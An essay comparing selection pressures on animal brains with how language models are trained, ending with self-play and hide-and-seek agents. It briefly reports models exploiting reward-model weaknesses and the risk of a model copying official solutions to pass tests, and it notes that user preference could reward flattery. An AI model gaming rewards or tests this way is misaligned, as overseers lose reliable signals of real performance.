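Short lives should make learning pay less, so soft-bodied cephalopods are a problem for the cognitive buffer hypothesis.

The value of learning a skill depends on how often an animal can use it, not on how long the animal lives. An octopus that makes three feeding decisions a day makes more than a thousand in a year. South African common octopuses eat more than 35 species, and octopuses open shellfish by pulling them apart or drilling through the shell, depending on the prey. An octopus that quickly learns which method works can benefit many times before it dies.

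This argument works better for food than for predators. An octopus that fails to open a clam can try another way, but one that responds wrongly to a shark may not survive. Predation should therefore favour reliable inherited defences as well as learning. Cuttlefish seem to have both. Young cuttlefish show false eyespots to predators that hunt by sight but flee from those that hunt by smell, and adults can learn to change their appearance for a food reward.

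### What octopuses show about crows and apes

Octopuses are good evidence that social life is not necessary for a large brain. None of the octopuses in Basava and colleagues' data lives in groups, though their distant ancestors could have been more social. This conclusion does not depend on the uncertain results for group living, because one lineage that evolved large brains without much social life is enough to support it.

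One narrower claim about social life remains possible, which is that the pressure came from mating. Males have to judge rivals, deceive them and sometimes avoid being eaten by their partner. Both Amodio and colleagues and the Brooks Institute bibliography treat these encounters as a possible influence on cephalopod intelligence. If they count as social life, the social intelligence hypothesis could apply to cephalopods too, but the pressure would be very different from keeping track of allies in a stable group.

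A second possibility is that social life is necessary for the full set of convergent cognitive abilities, even if a large brain can evolve without it. Octopuses are not a counterexample until they pass tests of causal reasoning, imagination and planning as strict as those used with crows.

Cephalopods also do not show what enlarged the brains of birds and mammals. Muthukrishna says in LSE's *New research finds ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size* (2026) that there is more than one path to intelligence, and group life could still have been the path for apes. Amodio and colleagues' comparison supports the idea of several paths. They list extractive foraging in cephalopods, corvids and apes but not in cetaceans, though sponge-using dolphins are a partial exception. They list lasting bonds in corvids, cetaceans and apes but not in cephalopods, so neither pressure clearly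 applies to all four groups.

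## Whether the pressures caused the brains and the abilities

Most hypotheses about animal intelligence involve two causal steps. A pressure such as group life or scarce fruit selects for a larger brain, and the larger brain gives the animal its abilities. Much of the evidence uses brain size as a stand-in for intelligence, so it concerns only the first step. But a pressure might enlarge the brain without improving planning. Fruit may have done this in primates by selecting for better vision. An ability might also improve through changes in the brain's wiring, without any change in its size.

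### How a correlation can mislead

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) warn in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that a factor correlated with brain size may be a result of larger brains rather than their cause, as seems to be the case for birds living in variable habitats.

A hidden common cause could also make brain size rise with group size. Imagine that rich habitats allow both larger brains and larger groups, and that habitat richness has a correlation of 0.7 with each. Even if brain size and group size have no effect on each other, their correlation will be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Holding habitat constant would remove it, but only if researchers could measure habitat perfectly. If their measure has a correlation of 0.7 with true richness, it has a correlation of 0.49 with brain size and with group size. The correlation that remains after controlling for it is

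(0.49 − 0.49 × 0.49) / (1 − 0.49²) = 0.33

So about two-thirds of the misleading correlation remains. This is a realistic worry because researchers in this field may record a species' diet as a single yes or no.

Results can also depend on which predictors and data a researcher chooses. In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) collected data on 40 primate species and six common predictors of brain size: the numbers of females and males in a group, the age at which females mature, lifespan, innovation and the share of fruit in the diet. Six predictors form 63 possible combinations, and each predictor appears in 32 of them. The researchers ran a regression on every combination for the whole brain and again for the neocortex, allowing for body weight and shared ancestry. The table shows how many of the 32 models containing each predictor found it significant. It leaves out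 the number of males, which was hardly ever significant.

| Predictor | Whole brain | Neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Females in the group | 4 | 32 |
| Fruit in the diet | 26 | 0 |
| Lifespan | 26 | 6 |
| Age at maturity | 2 | 11 |
| Innovation | 0 | 0 |

Someone who favours the ecological hypothesis could report the whole-brain results, and someone who favours the social brain hypothesis could report the neocortex results. Some of the instability is less serious than it looks. The P-value for fruit in the whole-brain models ranged only from 0.007 to 0.061, so the evidence changed little when the P-value crossed 0.05.

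Changing the data had larger effects. DeCasien and colleagues had found that diet, but not group size, predicted primate brain size. When Wartel and colleagues updated the data on diet and group size, neither was a significant predictor. When they kept the original diet and group-size data but used different brain measurements, group size was significant and diet was not.

They also recalculated "Dunbar's number", the group size of about 150 that Dunbar had predicted for humans from the primate data. With newer data and a correction for shared ancestry, the prediction fell to 22 people, with a 95% range from far below one person to more than 300 million.

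Wartel and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not justify singling out any of these hypotheses as the main explanation. That seems right for this kind of comparison, but it does not refute them. Body size alone explained 94% of the variation in brain size, and 40 species are too few to separate the effects of six related predictors on the remaining variation. The results would probably be unstable even if one of the pressures had been important.

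### Brains as by-products

Even a reliable link between a pressure and brain size would not prove that selection favoured larger brains for their own sake. The brain could have grown because selection favoured another trait that shares some of the same genes. The standard equation for the response to selection shows how this works:

change in average traits = G × selection gradient

The selection gradient lists how much an increase in each trait, with the others held constant, improves an animal's reproductive success. G is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries show how much heritable variation each trait has, and the other entries show how far the traits vary together. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles use the example

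G = (1, 0.5; 0.5, 1)

where the semicolon starts a new row. If the first trait is fertility and the second is brain size, then

change in fertility = 1 × selection on fertility + 0.5 × selection on brain size

change in brain size = 0.5 × selection on fertility + 1 × selection on brain size

| Selection on fertility | Selection on brain size | Change in fertility | Change in brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
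| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the first row, selection acts only on fertility, but brain size still changes by half as much. In the second row, brains get larger even though selection acts against larger brains, perhaps because of the energy they use.

With this G, such a by-product need not last, because some heritable variants affect one trait more than the other, so selection can eventually bring both traits to their best values. But suppose every variant that raises fertility raises brain size by the same amount, so that all four entries in G are 1. If selection on fertility is 1 and selection on brain size is −1, neither trait changes. The population keeps larger brains than would be best because no available variant can shrink the brain without also lowering fertility.

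### A model of human brain evolution

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a simulation in which large human brains evolve as a by-product. It covers several hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. The simulation contains only females, and works roughly as follows:

1. A female divides the energy she has for growth among her brain, her mature ovarian follicles (the sacs that hold eggs ready for release) and the rest of her body. Her genes set the shares at each age.
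2. Her brain stores skills that help her obtain more energy.
3. She uses these skills in four kinds of challenge: finding food alone, finding it with a partner, competing with another female, and competing alongside a partner against another pair.
4. Her fertility depends only on how many mature follicles she has. Her chance of survival is the same at every age and does not depend on her brain.

The mix that best reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of *Homo sapiens* was 60% ecological challenges faced alone, 30% cooperative challenges and 10% challenges between groups. For Neanderthals it was 80% ecological and 20% cooperative. Under the *Homo sapiens* conditions, adult brain mass rose from about 0.6 kilograms to about 1.3, close to the average for women today.

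This happened mainly because females faced more ecological challenges and learning remained useful even for those who were already skilled. The second change could represent cumulative culture, since an expert can keep learning useful things if the group has accumulated enough knowledge.

Social challenges did not enlarge the brain in the same way. Cooperation led to smaller brains, because a female could rely on her partner's skills. Competition between individuals set off arms races, but human-sized brains used too much energy to be a stable outcome. In this model, at least, the arms race described by many supporters of the social intelligence hypothesis does not explain the human brain.

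Ecology and culture expanded the brain without direct selection for brain size or skill. Selection acted only on follicle numbers, but females with variants that increased brain growth also tended to have more follicles later in life. Without this genetic link, brain size would not have evolved.

"By-product" has a narrow meaning here, because a simulated female's brain is still useful to her. Its skills bring in energy that her body can use for growth and reproduction. Early in the simulation, a larger brain usually improved reproductive success once these indirect effects were included, but the overall effect was slightly negative by the time brains reached human size. Difficult foraging still counts as a selection pressure in the broad sense, since it affects which heritable variants leave more offspring.

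The finding that selection did not act directly on the brain also follows from the assumptions. If skills helped females escape predators, selection would act on skills through survival. An earlier study concluded that direct selection must have enlarged hominin brains, but it assumed that selection on traits other than brain and body size was irrelevant. Both conclusions depend heavily on which traits the researchers allowed selection to act on.

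The model also simplifies by having females reproduce by cloning, keeping the mix of challenges the same throughout life, and representing culture only as a change in the benefits of learning. Of its 26 parameters, 12 came from measurements. The researchers estimated the others only partly from data, set them by hand or fitted them. They chose the mix of challenges to match adult brain and body sizes, so the match is not independent evidence for the 60:30:10 split.

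The ages at which brains finish growing are a better test. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report ages of 2–3 years for the early species *Homo habilis*, 7–8 for *Homo erectus* and more than 12 for modern humans, which is the order they expected. But other results fit poorly. In the simulations, Neanderthal brains reached full size much earlier in evolution than fossils indicate, and *Homo habilis* brains swung between 400 grams and almost 1,000 before settling. Simulated modern humans also became fertile before their last growth spurt, whereas real humans become fertile after it.

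The model shows that ecology and culture could have enlarged the human brain without direct selection for intelligence, but not that they did. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose building rival models and comparing their predictions with the evidence. An obvious rival would be a model in which skills also improve survival.

### Whether larger brains bring better abilities

The step from brain to ability also needs testing. The 2014 comparison of self-control in 36 species by Evan MacLean and colleagues linked better performance to larger brains as well as varied diets. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* reports their suggestion that a larger brain has more neurons and so more potential for new areas that help control impulses. But it also cites later experiments in which smaller-brained animals did about as well as larger-brained ones.

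The tests may be part of the problem. In the A-not-B task, an experimenter repeatedly hides food in one place and then, while the animal watches, hides it in another. To pass, the animal has to resist going back to the first place. But an animal that pays little attention to human hands could fail even if it has good self-control. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues found that training in following hands improved performance on this task.

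Breeding experiments test the effects of brain size more directly. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred some guppies for larger brains and others for smaller ones. Logan, Avin and colleagues report in *Beyond Brain Size* that the two lines came to differ by about 15% in relative brain size. The lines also differed in learning and survival, but almost all of these differences depended on the fish's sex or the details of the test. In one experiment with predators, for example, brain size affected survival in females but not in males.

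These results are stronger evidence than a correlation between species because the researchers chose which fish bred. But breeding for brain size can also change other heritable traits, just as selection on fertility changed brain size in the example above. Logan and colleagues add that an experiment focused on total brain size may miss changes in particular regions that explain the behaviour.

Abilities can also change without a noticeable change in brain size. Researchers gave mice the human version of the protein encoded by *FOXP2*, a gene involved in human language. The mice did better on some learning tasks, though their brains showed no large change in size or structure. Comparing brain sizes would not reveal a change like this.

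Fish also challenge the assumption that larger brains mean better abilities. According to *The Fish Challenge to Vertebrate Cognitive Evolution* (Triki, van Schaik and Bshary), an average bird or mammal has a brain about ten times as large as that of a fish of the same body size. Yet various fish have passed tests of flexibility, self-control, number and spatial memory. Groupers, which hunt with moray eels, seem to know when they need a partner and which eels are good partners. Chimpanzees make similar choices when they need help pulling in food.

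Fish do less well than birds and mammals on some harder tests. When fish had to remember which side of a barrier an object had moved behind, they chose correctly 50 to 75% of the time, where 50% is chance. Primates, dolphins and birds reached up to 90%. In another experiment, animals learned which of two coloured shapes earned a reward, and were then given more pairs to learn. Trout and sticklebacks remembered up to five pairs, and chickens, mice and rats up to eight. One elephant still remembered all 22 pairs when the experimenters stopped.

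Triki and colleagues think these differences are too small to explain brains ten times as large. They attribute most of the extra tissue to the senses, control of movement and coordination between the two. If half of a fish's brain were devoted to cognition, they argue, the same amount of tissue would fill only 5% of a brain ten times as large. The one-half is a guess, but other evidence supports the general idea. Elephantfishes, which find prey using electric signals, have brains about as large for their bodies as those of average birds and mammals. A study of birds found that eye size and the shapes of beaks and limbs predicted brain size. When the analysis included these traits, social and environmental challenges did not predict it.

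If this is right, a pressure could enlarge the brain without doing much for causal reasoning or planning. But larger brains could still add to intelligence. The fish evidence comes from many species, and a fish that passes a simple test of an ability may not have that ability to the degree a crow or an ape does. Triki and colleagues also review evidence that birds and mammals have some general intelligence, meaning that individuals that do well on one task tend to do well on others. In fish, success on one task does little to predict success on another. Larger brains might therefore help animals use the same abilities across many problems.

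### Whether better performers leave more offspring

If a pressure selected for intelligence, more intelligent animals should have survived or bred better. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of 26 species that tested individual animals' cognition and then recorded some measure of their survival or reproduction. Of the 211 relationships reported between test performance and these measures, 149 (71%) were not significant, 48 favoured animals that did better on the tests, and 14 favoured those that did worse.

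If test performance made no difference, about 11 of the 211 results (5%) would be significant by chance, and roughly half of those would be positive. The 48 positive results far exceed that, although results from the same study are not independent. But studies with larger samples, which should detect real effects more easily, were less likely to find one. This suggests publication bias. About 70% of the significant results also applied only in certain cases, such as to one sex, and none of the researchers had registered their predictions beforehand.

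The studies could also have missed real benefits. They found links with survival more often than with reproduction, perhaps because researchers often counted the young from only one breeding season in animals that breed for many years. Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025), in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, note that most studies last only two or three years, so they could miss selection that acts mainly during rare bad years. In social animals, less capable individuals may benefit from the decisions of skilled companions, which would hide the advantage of skill. And if past selection was strong enough for every animal to inherit the favourable variants, there would be no heritable differences left to study. The weak results make it hard to show that selection favours intelligence now, but they do not rule out that it did in the past.

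It also matters whether selection for one ability improves the others. Sol and colleagues describe a study of pheasants in which self-control and learning to tell cues apart were both moderately heritable, but only weakly linked genetically. In the equation above, this means the off-diagonal entry in G is small, so selection for one would do little to improve the other. If the abilities in the convergent cognitive profile were equally separate, a single pressure would be unlikely to produce all four. But the study covers only two abilities in one species, and the correlations that Reader and colleagues found between abilities across primates suggest that abilities are more closely linked.

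### Whether the abilities are the same in different animals

Barton and Barrett's doubts that octopuses think like vertebrates also apply to comparisons of crows and apes. They think researchers took ideas such as reasoning, planning and self-control from theories of human thought and then looked for them in other species. Scientists treat apes as the standard for crows, asking whether crows are "feathered apes", and never the reverse.

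Barton and Barrett cite experiments with human infants to support their view that thinking depends on the body. Infants often fail the A-not-B task, but some pass if an experimenter puts weights on their arms or stands them up. Barton and Barrett argue that these changes should make no difference if the test measured only an infant's mental picture of where a hidden object is. In another experiment, three primate species watched sleight-of-hand tricks, and how well they predicted the outcome depended partly on whether their species had opposable thumbs.

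The infant experiment shows that the test depends on more than memory, but the infants may still have known where the object was. A habit of reaching to the first place could have hidden that knowledge until the weights disrupted the habit. Triki and colleagues take a similar view of animals and want experiments that remove obstacles to sensing and movement, as when chimpanzees were allowed to solve the trap-tube problem with their fingers instead of a tool. Barton and Barrett consider this a mistake because they think no separate ability is left to measure once the body is removed from the problem.

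The critics are right that the list of abilities favours things humans do well and leaves out skills such as echolocation, so it can make intelligent animals look more like humans than they are. But a test inspired by human psychology can still reveal something real about a crow. If a crow repeatedly chooses the tool it will need ten minutes later, that behaviour needs an explanation.

The best reply to Barton and Barrett is that hypotheses about selection require only that species behave similarly. Thinking affects an animal's survival through what the animal does and how much energy its brain uses. Two species could therefore evolve similar planning behaviour under the same pressure, even if their brains produce it differently. Barton and Barrett accept that behaviour can converge. Showing that the underlying thinking has also converged would take stricter evidence, such as crows and apes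 making the same kinds of mistakes when a familiar problem changes.

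## What the training of artificial networks rewards

Developers choose an artificial network's training objective, so nobody has to infer what the training rewards, whereas biologists have to infer which pressures acted on the ancestors of crows and apes. It is harder to say whether the training contains anything like group life, foraging or the other pressures on animals.

### Three kinds of reward

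A language model's training has several stages, each starting from the network that the previous one produced. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the network gives every possible next token a probability, and its error, or loss, is

loss = −ln(probability of the token that actually came next)

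Suppose the text so far is "the crow bent the wire into a", the next word is "hook", and only three words are possible.

| Word | Probability before | Slope of the loss | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| hook | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
| ring | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| knot | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The network produces a score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities. Each word's slope is how fast the loss would change if that word's score rose. For the right word, the slope is the probability minus 1, and for a wrong word it is the probability. Subtracting the slopes from the scores lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.38. In a real network, gradient descent changes the parameters that produce the scores, not the scores.

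The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models, the largest of which was trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Anything the network learns that improves its predictions lowers the loss. It might predict "hook" because it has learned something about wire and buckets, or because the word often follows "bent the wire into a". Training rewards both equally on this sentence, but only knowledge of wire and buckets would help with an unfamiliar one.

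A second kind of training rewards answers that people like. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that human raters compare pairs of answers, and a "reward model" learns from their choices to score new ones. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. But an answer can score well without being good. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when it was smaller or less capable.

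The third kind uses tasks with checkable results, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass tests. In NVIDIA's software tasks, the model had up to 200 turns to repair code, then received a reward of 1 if the code passed hidden tests and 0 if it failed. The learning method compares each attempt's reward with the average for several attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so in a simplified version each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all 16 fail, the comparison provides no guidance.

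A model could also pass the tests by finding and copying the official solution, so the NVIDIA team deleted later versions of the code from the practice environment and blocked downloads that might contain it.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, showed that natural selection and gradient descent have the same basic form. For a single trait, the earlier equation for selection on fertility and brain size reduces to

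change in average = slope of fitness × heritable variance of the trait

If three equally common variants have trait values of 1, 2 and 3 and relative fitness of 0.8, 1 and 1.2, fitness rises by 0.2 per unit of the trait. The trait's variance is 2/3, so its average rises by 0.13, from 2 to 2.13. Gradient descent has no population, so instead of a variance it multiplies the slope at the network's current parameters by a step size that the developers choose. With a slope of 0.2 and a step size of 0.5, a parameter at 2 would move to 2.1.

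Natural selection cannot change a population whose members all have the same heritable variants, however useful a change would be. Gradient descent can adjust any parameter for which the slope of the loss is not zero. It also uses a separate slope for each of billions of parameters, whereas an animal's number of offspring is a single number that depends on its whole body and a good deal of luck. But natural selection can change the brain's layout and how it develops, while gradient descent usually adjusts a network whose layout the developers have already fixed.

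The choice of procedure may matter less than these differences suggest. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, improved language models without calculating slopes. In each round they made 30 copies of a model with small random changes to all the parameters, scored the copies on a task, and moved the original towards the copies that scored well. On a task that required combining given numbers to reach a target number, a model with 3 billion parameters went from 10% correct to 60.5%, while the best of the standard reinforcement learning methods reached 32.5%. But gradient descent had already trained these models, so the experiment doesn't show whether variation and selection could build a language model from scratch.

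Frank's equation holds whether performance means finding fruit or predicting words. The objective therefore probably matters more to the comparison with animals than the procedure that improves performance on it.

### Evolution or a single lifetime

Gradient descent might correspond to evolution or to what one animal learns during its life. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argued against the comparison with evolution. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI's abilities, which some people expect because human abilities grew quickly after a long period of slow evolution.

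Pope thinks the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. In most animals, death then erases what the brain learned, and evolution takes one small step. Culture let humans keep some of this learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope estimates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep the result, so they do not lose learning on this scale.

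Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) also compares next-token prediction to how a brain learns during its lifetime, by predicting what it will sense next. But Alexander includes a counterpart to evolution, the AI company, which designs the learning system and seeks profit. He adds that the objective that shapes a system does not determine what the system thinks about. Evolution favoured reproduction, for example, yet people doing arithmetic are not thinking about having children.

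Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, make the comparison that Pope rejects. They treat gradient descent as the counterpart of genetic evolution, and in-context learning as that of flexibility within a lifetime. In-context learning is a trained network's ability to learn a new task from its input without changing its parameters, much as an animal can learn without changing its genes. They present the comparison as one of function and do not claim that the mechanisms are alike.

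Pope and Alexander are right that gradient descent resembles individual learning in one important way. In both, a single system keeps the results of correcting its errors. But a young crow inherits a brain that selection has already shaped, whereas a network normally begins pretraining with random parameters, so gradient descent has to supply both what a crow would inherit and what it would learn. If gradient descent also produces the ability to learn, as Ku and colleagues suppose, comparing it with evolution is useful too.

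### How varied tasks can produce a learner

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, tested a version of Stephens's idea that learning is worthwhile when conditions change between lifetimes but not within them. They trained artificial networks on a game with two levers. The first always gave a reward of 0. The second gave rewards that varied around an average. This average stayed the same within a game but varied between games, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σ.

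Each network had a memory of its actions and rewards so far. Gradient descent adjusted its parameters across many games, but within a game the network could learn only by using its memory.

In a simplified version of the experiment, one pull would reveal the second lever's average payment exactly. That pull loses 1 on average, but the player can then use whichever lever is better. If σ is 0.5, the second lever is better in only 2% of games, and trying it is worthwhile only if the game lasts at least 237 pulls. If σ is 2, it is better in 31% of games, and 4 pulls are enough.

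Lange and Sprekeler found that ignoring the second lever was best when that lever was very unlikely to be better, or when its rewards were too erratic for a player to judge in time. The trained networks followed this logic, with some always pulling the first lever and others trying the second and acting on what they found. Near the boundary between conditions that favored learning and those that didn't, 1,000 networks with different starting parameters split into learners and non-learners, so chance also mattered. In a second task, networks with short "lives" kept returning to a small reward in a fixed place, while those with longer lives searched for larger rewards whose locations changed.

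Lange and Sprekeler had built training around repeated chances to learn. Ordinary pretraining isn't designed this way, yet language models learn in context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, investigated whether the training data could explain this. They trained networks on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth character to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels. In the test, the network had to label characters it had never seen in training, using only the examples in the sequence.

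Networks developed in-context learning only when the training data contained many different characters and the same character tended to recur within a sequence. Natural language has similar properties. A rare name may be absent from thousands of pages and then appear ten times on one, so it helps to use information from earlier on the page. In-context learning also became stronger when a character's label varied between sequences but not within them, which is close to the pattern Stephens described.

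Only transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, learned in context from these data. Recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and carry a running memory, did not. Recurrent networks can still become learners when training rewards learning directly, as Lange and Sprekeler's did. In most of Chan and colleagues' experiments, networks that were better at in-context learning remembered the training labels less well. Networks could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, as words are in many languages.

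More recently, Ku and colleagues separated the causes more carefully by varying how often the correct labels changed during training and how reliable the examples in the input were. To see whether a network relied on its parameters or on the examples, they gave it examples that contradicted the current labels. Networks relied on their parameters when the labels were stable, and on the examples when the labels changed often and the examples were reliable, which is the pattern biologists would expect in animals.

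When the examples were perfectly reliable, networks went on using them even if the labels never changed, which is not what biologists would expect. In animals, selection should replace the ability to learn, which takes resources to maintain, with a fixed response when conditions are stable. Ku and colleagues suggest that a network may need almost no resources to keep the ability, or that memorising 1,623 characters was too hard. Difficulty did affect what networks learned first. With the full set they began by using the examples, but with only 100 characters they began by memorising labels.

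Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked out how much data each solution needs. In their model, every document has one of *D* topics, and each topic has its own frequencies for the *K* words in the vocabulary. A network can memorise the topics and work out which one it is reading. Or it can estimate the frequencies from the document so far, giving each word the probability

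(times the word has appeared + 1) / (words so far + *K*)

With a vocabulary of four words, a word that has appeared three times in the first six words gets a probability of 4/10, and a word that has not appeared gets 1/10. This rule also works for topics that were not in the network's training data.

Memorising 512 topics with 32 words each means learning about 16,000 numbers, which takes many times that many words of data. The data needed to learn the in-context rule does not depend on the number of topics, so transformers trained on many topics learned the rule first. With still more data, they memorised the topics and got worse at new ones. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also links varied tasks to in-context learning. With 10 training tasks, error on new tasks rose as training went on, while with 100 it fell steadily.

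It is unclear whether variety can make in-context learning permanent. Cagnetta and Christensen expect any sufficiently flexible network to memorise its topics eventually, given unlimited data, but *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that above some level of diversity a network never returns to memorising.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also distinguishes two meanings of "diversity" in this research. It can mean many tasks of one kind or several kinds of task, a little like the difference between cracking many nuts and eating a varied diet. In an experiment the paper describes, networks learned faster when trained on a mix of kinds than when trained on each kind separately.

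These experiments are good evidence that varied training can produce a network that learns in context, even when no one rewards learning itself. But the networks were small, and they learned labels, curves or word frequencies in context. None of the tasks required causal reasoning or planning.

### The animal pressures one by one

| Pressure on animals | Nearest counterpart in training | How it compares |
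|---|---|---|
| Living with others | Human raters and simulated users | Another form, without lasting relationships |
| Finding food | Searching for information | Hunger is absent, but searching has a counterpart |
| Handling objects | Software tools | Another form, without a body |
| Changing environments | Varied text and tasks | Another form, without danger |
| Learning from others | Human writing and other models' outputs | Mostly present only in the data |

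Pleasing raters is social because success depends on someone else's judgement, but a rater is not a rival, mate or ally, and the model and rater have no shared history to manage. The closest parallel to an arms race involves the reward model. As NVIDIA's models got better at exploiting theirs, the engineers adapted by building a stronger one. Developers can also train agents together, so that each has to adapt to the others. Otherwise, language models encounter social life mainly through text. Predicting what a character will say next may require keeping track of what that character knows, but the character cannot react to a wrong prediction.

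Developers decide a network's size before training starts, and a larger network does not have to help obtain the extra energy it uses, as a larger brain does. The smallest K2-Horizon model has about 0.9 billion parameters because it has to fit on phones. Some training tasks do resemble foraging, though. NVIDIA's training included questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, and the model had limited room to keep what it had already found.

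Training a model to use software tools more closely resembles the corresponding pressure on animals. The model types a command, sees what happened and chooses its next action, often in a long sequence where the order matters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning was more stable and reached a higher level when pretraining had included examples of tool use. A New Caledonian crow's inherited habit of poking sticks into holes might give it a similar head start. But a model that edits a file does not have to grip it or aim at it, so this training leaves out much of what makes cracking a nut difficult.

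Training on varied tasks reproduces the learning part of the cognitive buffer hypothesis, and reinforcement learning adds to the variety. NVIDIA trained its model with many tool formats so that it would not depend on any one of them. Training does not reproduce the hypothesis's link with survival. A bird may die if it misjudges a drought, whereas a mistake in training leads only to a small correction to the network. A network also does not benefit from a long life in which to use what it has learned.

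Learning from others is the hardest pressure to classify, because nearly everything a language model learns in pretraining comes from other people's records and, increasingly, from other models. The data for K2-Horizon included about 10 trillion artificially generated tokens, and NVIDIA used several other companies' models as teachers. Among animals, selection can favour those that are good at finding and following a skilled companion. In pretraining, however, imitation is the task itself, and developers choose the sources and filter out bad examples, so the network gets the benefits of culture with little pressure to become better at choosing a teacher.

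Developers also select among whole models. At the end of pretraining, the NVIDIA team compared many averaged versions of its network and kept one with a good balance of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Successful designs also spread, as when the K2 Team took the number of layers and other dimensions of three of its models from the earlier Qwen3 family. This selection is more like breeding than natural selection, because people choose with a purpose and can borrow a feature from an unrelated line. Users take part too, because a company whose models they prefer has more money and more reason to build similar ones. This could reward flattery as well as usefulness.

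Computing power is a poor measure of this outer loop's influence. A decision to add tool use to the training data takes very little computation but can change what the network learns throughout a training run. Pope would regard the loop as weak, based on an estimate that all the tuning of OpenAI's GPT-4 used less computing power than its final training run.

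## Social pressures recreated among artificial agents

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) argues that AI researchers should train agents together. An agent that learns alone becomes only as clever as its surroundings require, so engineers have to keep building harder surroundings for it. The paper gives the example of a one-player game on a Go board, in which the aim is to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

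### How agents set one another problems

Leibo and colleagues use the word "autocurriculum" for a sequence of new challenges that learning agents create for one another as they adapt. Between two opponents it works like this:

1. Agent A learns a strategy that beats agent B.
2. B's old strategy now earns less, so B needs a reply.
3. B also has to learn how to carry out that reply, move by move, and may gain new skills in the process.
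4. Once B succeeds, A's strategy stops working, and A has a new problem.

Each agent only tries to win more often, but its opponent keeps changing, so it has to find new ways to win even though it isn't looking for novelty. Humphrey and others proposed the same kind of arms race for primates, with natural selection in place of training.

Groups can create challenges through competition between groups and among their own members. Competition between groups rewards cooperation within each one, because groups whose members cooperate well tend to win. To see how members compete among themselves, suppose ten families fish in one lake. An extra fish is worth 1 unit to the family that catches it, but catching it does 3 units of damage to the stock, and all ten families share that damage equally. The family gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while the ten families together lose 2. This is a social dilemma, a situation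 in which each member gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if all do it.

The families could punish overfishing, but each would rather let others do it, which is another social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues think cooperation can produce a long series of problems in this way. They point to simulations of shared resources in which some agents learned to penalise those that took too much.

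### How adaptation can go in circles

An autocurriculum does not always lead to progress. If one player keeps choosing rock, the other learns to choose paper, the first switches to scissors, and the second switches to rock. Each new strategy beats the one before it, but the players end up repeating old strategies.

The same thing can happen in self-play, where a system trains by competing or cooperating with copies or earlier versions of itself. A system that trains only against its latest version may forget how to beat older ones, so developers often use a large and varied pool of past opponents. Suppose an agent has faced a rock player and then a paper player, and a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

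| Choice | Score against the latest opponent (paper) | Average score against both |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | −1 | −0.5 |
| Paper | 0 | 0.5 |
| Scissors | 1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, if an agent's earlier opponent plays rock and its latest plays paper, an agent that trains only against the latest switches to scissors, which loses to rock, while one that trains against both stays with paper, which loses to neither. Once the pool contains equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, every choice does equally well, so the agent has nothing more to learn.

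Training against a pool of opponents can stop an agent from losing skills, but the agent can gain new ones only if the game, like Go, has more to discover. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go through self-play, rediscovered several patterns known to human experts and later dropped some of them in favour of new variations.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2020) tested whether competition could lead agents to use objects. The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, built a simulated game of hide-and-seek with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move during the first 96. After that, the hiders earned 1 point per step if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them,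 while the seekers received the opposite score. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they earned no points for doing so.

| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters by locking boxes in place | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
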